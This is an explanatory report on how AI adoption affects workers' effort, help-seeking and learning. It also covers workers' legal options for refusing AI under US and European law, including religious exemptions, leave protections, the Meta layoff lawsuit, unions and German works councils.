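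The research is still in progress and covers only one company. It has no similar company without AI for comparison, so it can't show how much of the extra work came from AI and how much from other causes, such as a demanding year. It does suggest that work can intensify without a mandate. A mandate might speed this up by raising expectations from the start, but a study of voluntary use can't test that.

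Other workers find that AI makes their jobs less tiring. At JetBrains, 51% of technical staff who used coding agents said the agents lowered the mental effort of their work, while 31% said the agents raised it. One of them wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". The mental effort people reported was almost unrelated to the hours they said they had saved, so an employer that tracks only time savings won't notice who is becoming exhausted.

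### Asking AI instead of a colleague

People who can ask a chatbot may talk to their colleagues less. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites 1986 research on Bell Labs, then one of the world's leading research laboratories. That research found that the lab's star performers stood out for building networks of colleagues who helped each other rather than for superior intelligence.

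Chow and colleagues tested whether AI use makes people less willing to ask for help. They asked 248 American knowledge workers who used AI at least a few times a week to imagine working on a presentation due the same day. Each participant read about ten scenarios, and in most of them had already used AI for part of the work. Participants then rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback, on a scale from 1 to 5.

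AI use lowered these ratings by an average of 0.24 points. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and was 0.26 points for feedback on the work itself. The drops for seeking reassurance and looking up facts were small enough to be due to chance. One participant expected better ideas from AI than from co-workers. Another said AI could not "fully replicate" the reassurance of a colleague who had been through the same project.

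Whether colleagues could see the AI conversation mattered more. Ratings were 0.31 points lower when people used AI privately than when they used it in a shared workspace. By a rough calculation from these averages, ratings were about 0.4 points lower with private use and 0.1 lower with shared use than without AI. Participants explained that a colleague who could see the conversation would already know the background and that they had tried to solve the problem themselves. But visibility can also discourage people from using AI, as it did with Almog's freelancers.

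Giving the AI access to company documents did not significantly change how willing people were to ask for help. This fits the interviews by Moss and colleagues, in which documents supplied only part of the context professionals needed.

The experiment measured what people said they would do, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't trust AI. A modest drop in requests for help isn't necessarily bad, because colleagues get fewer interruptions and someone who looks up a simple fact with AI loses little by not asking them. Chow and colleagues cite research that linked frequent AI use to loneliness, but found that it increased people's need for company and led them to help their colleagues more.

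### What junior staff learn

For junior employees, asking a senior colleague for help is also a way to learn the job. Chow and colleagues conclude that junior staff's relationships are more vulnerable to AI than managers' are, because they scored 0.50 points lower than managers on seeking help. The comparison covers only scenarios with AI, so junior staff might have scored lower without it too, and only 21 participants were managers. The scenarios described the colleagues as peers with similar experience, so they don't show whether AI leads juniors to ask their seniors for help less often.

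A doctor interviewed by Moss and colleagues described what can happen on a hospital ward. The senior physician asks an intern whether a patient with kidney disease can start a certain drug, and the intern doesn't know. While the team moves on to the patient's next problem, the doctor takes about 30 seconds to look up the answer with an AI tool that searches medical research. The patient benefits from a quick answer based on published evidence, and the intern hears it too, but may not hear how an experienced physician would have worked it out.

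Asking AI before asking a colleague could help or hinder juniors' learning. They can ask basic questions at any hour without looking incompetent, then take a better question to a senior colleague. But they may also accept a plausible answer to the wrong question and never find out, when a colleague who knows the project might have noticed the mistake.

The evidence doesn't yet settle which effect is larger. Chow and colleagues cite studies in which students with access to generative AI asked classmates and teachers for help less often, but this doesn't show that they learned less. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research linking routine, trusting use of AI to a decline in experts' unaided judgement. That decline involves skills the experts already had, so it doesn't show how well juniors acquire them. At JetBrains, technical staff used coding agents for learning in 28% of evaluations, but the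 survey didn't measure what they learned.

Juniors who turn to AI because they fear looking ignorant may overestimate the risk. Microsoft employees rated groups of qualities in human colleagues, and gave the highest average score to one that included curiosity, continuous learning and solving problems together. One respondent wrote that current knowledge of a field matters much less than the "willingness to learn and grow". Employees may be less patient in practice than in a survey, but a junior who asks a senior colleague for help shows a quality that many of them say they want.

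## Can workers refuse to use AI, and what protects them?

Employers in the United States can usually fire an employee who refuses to use AI. In every state except Montana, employment is at will by default, so an employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Employers can require workers to use a chatbot just as they can require a particular accounting program, and no federal law gives workers a general right to refuse.

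A worker who refuses to use AI therefore needs some other rule to protect her. Federal law requires employers to accommodate disabilities and religious beliefs, forbids them to punish workers for taking certain kinds of leave, and protects colleagues who object together. Some workers also have contracts that limit what an employer can demand. Most of these rules are older than generative AI, and courts have hardly begun to apply them to it.

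### Religious objections

David Durman edits grant applications and handles compliance at the University of Kentucky. He has been a humanist for about 30 years and believes that handing any decision-making to AI makes him less able to act on his values (Osmonbekov, 2026, *As bosses push workers to use AI*). In August 2026, he asked the university to excuse him from using AI. The university discussed his beliefs with him and his lawyer, and granted his request on 25 September.

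The exemption is narrow. Mollman (2026), in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*, reports that Durman does not have to use AI himself, but may still have to attend meetings that involve it, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that rely on it. The university had encouraged AI use but not required it, and Durman applied because he expected a requirement later. The university can review the arrangement as his job changes.

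Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, had obtained a similar exemption in May. Neither case sets a precedent, because both employers agreed without a court's involvement. *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) describes the two cases as little more than bosses and staff agreeing on how to do a job.

Both requests relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires an employer to accommodate a sincerely held religious belief unless doing so would cause the business undue hardship. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, accepts beliefs that few people share and moral beliefs that don't involve a god. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the EEOC does not accept political or economic views or personal preferences.

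The line between religious and secular objections is hard to draw for AI. *Navigating Religious Accommodation Requests and Legal Risk* (2026), a presentation by the law firm Seyfarth, lists lost jobs, environmental damage and harm to creative thinking as secular objections, and idolatry and the role of humanity in creation as religious ones. Durman objected to AI's effects on employment, the environment and creativity, which are all on the secular list, but he derived these objections from his humanism. Two colleagues could therefore refuse AI for the same stated reason, and Title VII would protect only the one who traces it to a system of belief.

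When an employee asks for a religious exemption from using AI, the law considers her own belief, not her church's doctrine. Pope Leo XIV, for example, warned in a May 2026 encyclical that AI should remain subordinate to human judgement, but he did not tell Catholics to avoid it. A Catholic employee could still ask for an exemption.

Until *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), employers could refuse a religious accommodation that had more than a minimal cost. The Supreme Court now requires them to show "substantial increased costs" relative to their business. If AI would save an administrator two hours a week and her time costs $40 an hour, excusing her from using it would cost about $4,000 a year, which a university with 33,000 employees would struggle to call substantial. According to a July 2026 OCWR outline on religious accommodation, extra work for her colleagues counts only if it affects the business,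 and their hostility to the request never counts.

No US court appears to have decided whether a worker can refuse to use generative AI on religious grounds. The closest decided case involved a worker at the coal company Consol Energy who objected on religious grounds to a biometric hand scanner that recorded attendance. The company refused to exempt him, even though it let other employees enter their time manually for non-religious reasons, according to MRA's *AI and Religious Accommodation*. He resigned, the EEOC sued, and in 2015 a federal jury awarded over half a million dollars, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* reports. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

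The manual alternative badly weakened Consol's case, and many employers have the same weakness with AI. HR Dive reports that a jury may look at how a company treated people who refused AI for non-religious reasons. If those people did their jobs without trouble, the company will struggle to show that excusing one more worker is a hardship. Gallup's 2026 surveys found that nearly half of US employees rarely or never use AI at work, so many workplaces have employees who manage without it.

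An exemption from using AI does little for an employee whose manager still evaluates her on it. The law firm Ogletree Deakins expects workers to also ask employers to ignore their non-use of AI in performance metrics. Requests also differ in scope. Law360's *Handling Religious Objections to AI Use* advises employers to ask whether a worker wants to avoid a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or any work that involved AI. Durman asked only to avoid using a tool, which is much easier to grant than a request to avoid all work involving AI.

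### Disability and protected leave

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires an employer to adapt the job for a qualified disabled worker unless this would involve "significant difficulty or expense". If a blind employee's screen-reading software doesn't work with the company chatbot, the employer may have to fix the problem, give her a different tool or let her work without one, but it doesn't have to expect less work from her. The Act protects her refusal only if her disability makes the tool unsuitable. No court seems to have published a ruling yet on a disabled worker who refused generative AI.

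Usage targets cause a different problem for people who are away from work. Suppose two engineers each use a million tokens a week, and one takes 12 weeks of parental leave during a half-year review period. Her total is 14 million, against 26 million for her colleague. A manager who compares the totals will think she uses AI 46% less, although both use it at the same rate when they are working.

Older guidance on sales figures deals with almost the same case. In a 2002 document, the EEOC describes a saleswoman who takes five months of leave for a disability. Her company compares everyone's sales over the year and automatically dismisses anyone more than 25% below the median. The EEOC considers it illegal to dismiss her without allowing for the months she was away. In *Pagel v. TIN* (2012), which also involved a salesperson, the federal appeals court in Chicago similarly held that an employer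 need not lower its standards for the time someone is at work, but may have to adjust them for time spent on medical leave.

Federal regulations on family and medical leave allow an employer to withhold a bonus for reaching a set goal from someone who missed the goal because of leave, if it treats other comparable leave the same way. So if the engineer missed a target of 20 million tokens because of leave, the company might lawfully deny her the bonus, but not dismiss her for missing the target.

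### The lawsuit against Meta

Twenty-six Meta employees who had taken protected leave sued the company on 13 July 2026 over its decision to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. They include eight women who had taken pregnancy or maternity leave and four men who had taken parental leave, according to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). The employees allege that Meta used token-usage dashboards, monitoring of keystrokes and other activity, and algorithm-assisted performance rankings to help choose whom to lay off.

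The plaintiffs argue that many of these scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on leave, and that Meta neither corrected the scores nor reviewed the affected people individually. This makes two kinds of legal claim possible. One is that Meta in effect punished employees for taking leave they were entitled to. The other is disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The complaint has 21 counts under federal and state laws, including California's rules on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025 (Tilo, 2026, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*).

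Some of the allegations don't depend on AI. One employee says his manager warned him that applying for leave would "definitely" lead to his dismissal, offered him a favourable performance letter if he didn't apply, and refused to put the threat in writing.

Meta denies the claims and says that people, not AI, made the decisions. Linh Doan, a human resources director, told the court that managers used neutral criteria, such as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location and skills (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). Meta also denies that AI usage was a basis for layoffs or performance reviews (Wiessner, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*). Its reviews officially grade the impact of AI rather than how much employees use it.

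If Meta's account is true, the claim that AI selected people for dismissal fails. The complaint about leave could still stand, because past performance ratings were among the criteria. If a manager had rated someone lower for the months she was away, a human who relied on that rating to decide layoffs would also have penalized her for taking leave. California's rules also cover software that only assists a human decision. The employees would still have to prove that their leave counted against them.

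On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the dismissals. He found "serious questions going to the merits", but the employees had no evidence to rebut Meta's declaration because they "were not in the rooms where it happened". They also had to show irreparable harm, and Orrick held that money could make up for lost pay, health insurance and shares. He took the situation of four employees with Meta-sponsored visas more seriously because they would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country, as Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains.

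At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the employees were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order either. He was not persuaded that they would probably succeed, and he thought their claims were better suited to arbitration, where they can still ask for an independent audit of the layoffs (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

Arbitration is a private process in which a hired arbitrator, rather than a court, decides a dispute. Meta's employees had to accept it as a condition of employment, so they can't bring a class action or put their case to a jury. Because the results are confidential, Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer who spoke to Black (2026) for *'Wave of the Future'*, expects the case to have little effect as a precedent even if the employees win. Other workers may never learn whether token counts influenced the layoffs, and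 an employee elsewhere who suspects the same thing would have to gather evidence from scratch.

### Objecting together

Workers who object as a group have a protection that a lone objector lacks. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, with or without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven workers who were fired for walking out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore. By the same reasoning, ten programmers who sign a letter against a token quota probably can't lawfully be fired for signing it. The law doesn't cover managers or public employees, such as Durman.

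The protection is weaker if the programmers keep working but refuse to use AI. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, has long held that employees can't refuse part of their work while collecting full pay. It calls this a partial strike and allows employers to dismiss people for it. The programmers could argue that they are doing all of their work and refusing only a tool, but the Board does not appear to have ruled on that argument. They would have stronger protection if they complained, bargained or went on a full strike.

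A union contract can settle whether workers may refuse to use AI. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The resulting contract let writers use AI if the company consented, but the company "can't require the writer to use AI software", according to the guild's summary. The company also had to disclose whether any material it gave a writer came from AI. This contract is about as close as American workers have come to a clear right to refuse AI. It covered only writing services and ran until 1 May 2026, and the union has to preserve such a clause in each new round of bargaining.

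Newsroom unions have more often won a say in how their employer introduces AI. The contract at the news organisation Politico required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI that would substantially affect people's jobs. It also required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico then published AI-generated live summaries of political events in 2024, and it offered subscribers a tool that generated reports. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. The ruling is a victory for the journalists, but it enforces notice, bargaining and editorial standards, so a reporter whose employer had met those requirements could not have used it to refuse AI.

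Without such a clause, a union has to rely on persuasion. In 2025 the legal news service Law360 began requiring reporters to run their stories through an AI tool that flags biased wording. Its union petitioned to make the tool voluntary.

### European rules

European law gives workers more information about AI, and in some countries more influence over it, but no general right to refuse to use it. The original Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 February 2025, required employers that use AI to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the staff who work with it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Neither version helps a worker who doesn't want to use AI, and the original gave employers a reason to make AI training compulsory.

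Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to "inform workers' representatives and the affected workers" before they use a high-risk AI system at work. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems include AI that evaluates employees' performance or influences promotions and dismissals. They don't normally include a chatbot that helps someone draft a letter, or a dashboard that only adds up tokens, since counting AI use doesn't require AI. Many AI mandates therefore fall outside this duty, although the Act lets member states and collective agreements give workers stronger protection.

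Germany gives workers a say through works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of employees. German courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, works councils have also been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess AI.

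A Hamburg labour court showed the limits of this right in January 2024. A company had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT and issued guidelines for it, and the works council asked the court to halt both until the company had negotiated. The court refused because employees used ChatGPT in a browser with their own accounts, so the employer received no data with which to monitor them. The guidelines also concerned how employees did their work, over which the council has no veto.

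A German employer could therefore probably instruct staff to use AI without the council's consent, but it would need that consent to put up a leaderboard or give managers a dashboard of individual token counts. This makes a mandate much harder to enforce, because an instruction that nobody can check is close to encouragement. The council can trade its consent for concessions, such as a promise that managers will see only team totals or that nobody will lose a bonus over the figures. An American employer without a union can install the same dashboard without anyone's consent.

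### Should workers have a right to refuse?

Whittney Barth of Emory Law School believes the law should protect employees whose jobs require them to use AI in ways that conflict with their religious beliefs (Van Witsen (2026)). Much of the argument from conscience also applies to secular objectors. Someone hired in 2019 to edit grant applications didn't agree to pass them to a machine that she thinks harms people. Employers can reply that jobs have always changed, and that nobody has a right to refuse email. Durman answers that generative AI can take over a person's thinking and decisions, whereas a tool like autocorrect doesn't. It is harder to answer the practical objection that employers can't tell whether a refusal comes from conscience, and that a broad right would also cover people who simply dislike learning new software.

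Other workers refuse because they think AI makes their work worse. They are sometimes right, and professionals remain responsible for the mistakes. But people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. In METR's study, developers believed AI had made them faster on tasks where it had slowed them down. Someone who dislikes AI could make the opposite error and underestimate how much it helps. An employer can avoid this dispute by judging the finished work. Engineers then need no right to refuse AI if they deliver good code on time without it, and they can't blame an AI requirement if they fall behind.

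Skill is less straightforward, because the worker and the employer may have opposite interests. An analyst who lets a chatbot write all her first drafts may lose an ability that her next employer would pay for, while her present employer gets faster drafts. The employer can answer that experience with AI is itself a skill other employers want. In an American Psychological Association survey cited by Osmonbekov, 37% of workers worried about falling behind colleagues if they didn't use AI, so many would probably not exercise a right to refuse. As a modest compromise, employers could set aside some work for people to do without AI, which would also give them staff who can catch the AI's mistakes.

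Workers have the best case for refusing AI when its use requires close monitoring. The complaint against Meta describes a programme that recorded keystrokes, screen content, messages and browsing on company devices. More than 1,000 employees reportedly signed a petition against it, and Meta reportedly paused it in June 2026 after a security incident exposed private conversations and performance data within the company. The harm in such a case falls on employees, who can't prevent it by working carefully. Employers need some records for billing and security, but those needs justify keeping only a few. Limits on monitoring would help more than a right to refuse, because they would also protect employees who are happy to use AI.

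Refusing a tool also differs from refusing a task. If Durman edits an application by hand, the university still gets an edited application, perhaps a little later, whereas if a programmer refuses to work on a surveillance product, somebody else has to do it. In 2011 Germany's Federal Labour Court considered the case of a Muslim supermarket worker who refused to put alcohol on the shelves. It held that the employer had to look for other work he could do, but could dismiss him if there was none.

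Workers have stronger legal protection when the task they refuse is illegal. Many US states forbid employers to fire someone for refusing to break the law, a principle that goes back to a 1959 California case about a man whose employer, a union, had told him to lie under oath. The principle may protect a hospital clerk who refuses to paste patient records into an unapproved chatbot, if pasting them would violate privacy law. It would not protect her for refusing to use a chatbot that the hospital had properly approved.

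As employers redesign jobs around AI, using the tool becomes harder to separate from doing the job. An engineer who writes code by hand can still do her job where AI is optional, but if her job is to direct a dozen AI agents and check their output, she can't refuse to use AI without refusing the job itself. Even under the stricter test in *Groff*, her employer would probably not have to keep her in that position. The same could happen to Durman if the university has AI edit the grant applications and pays administrators only to supervise it.
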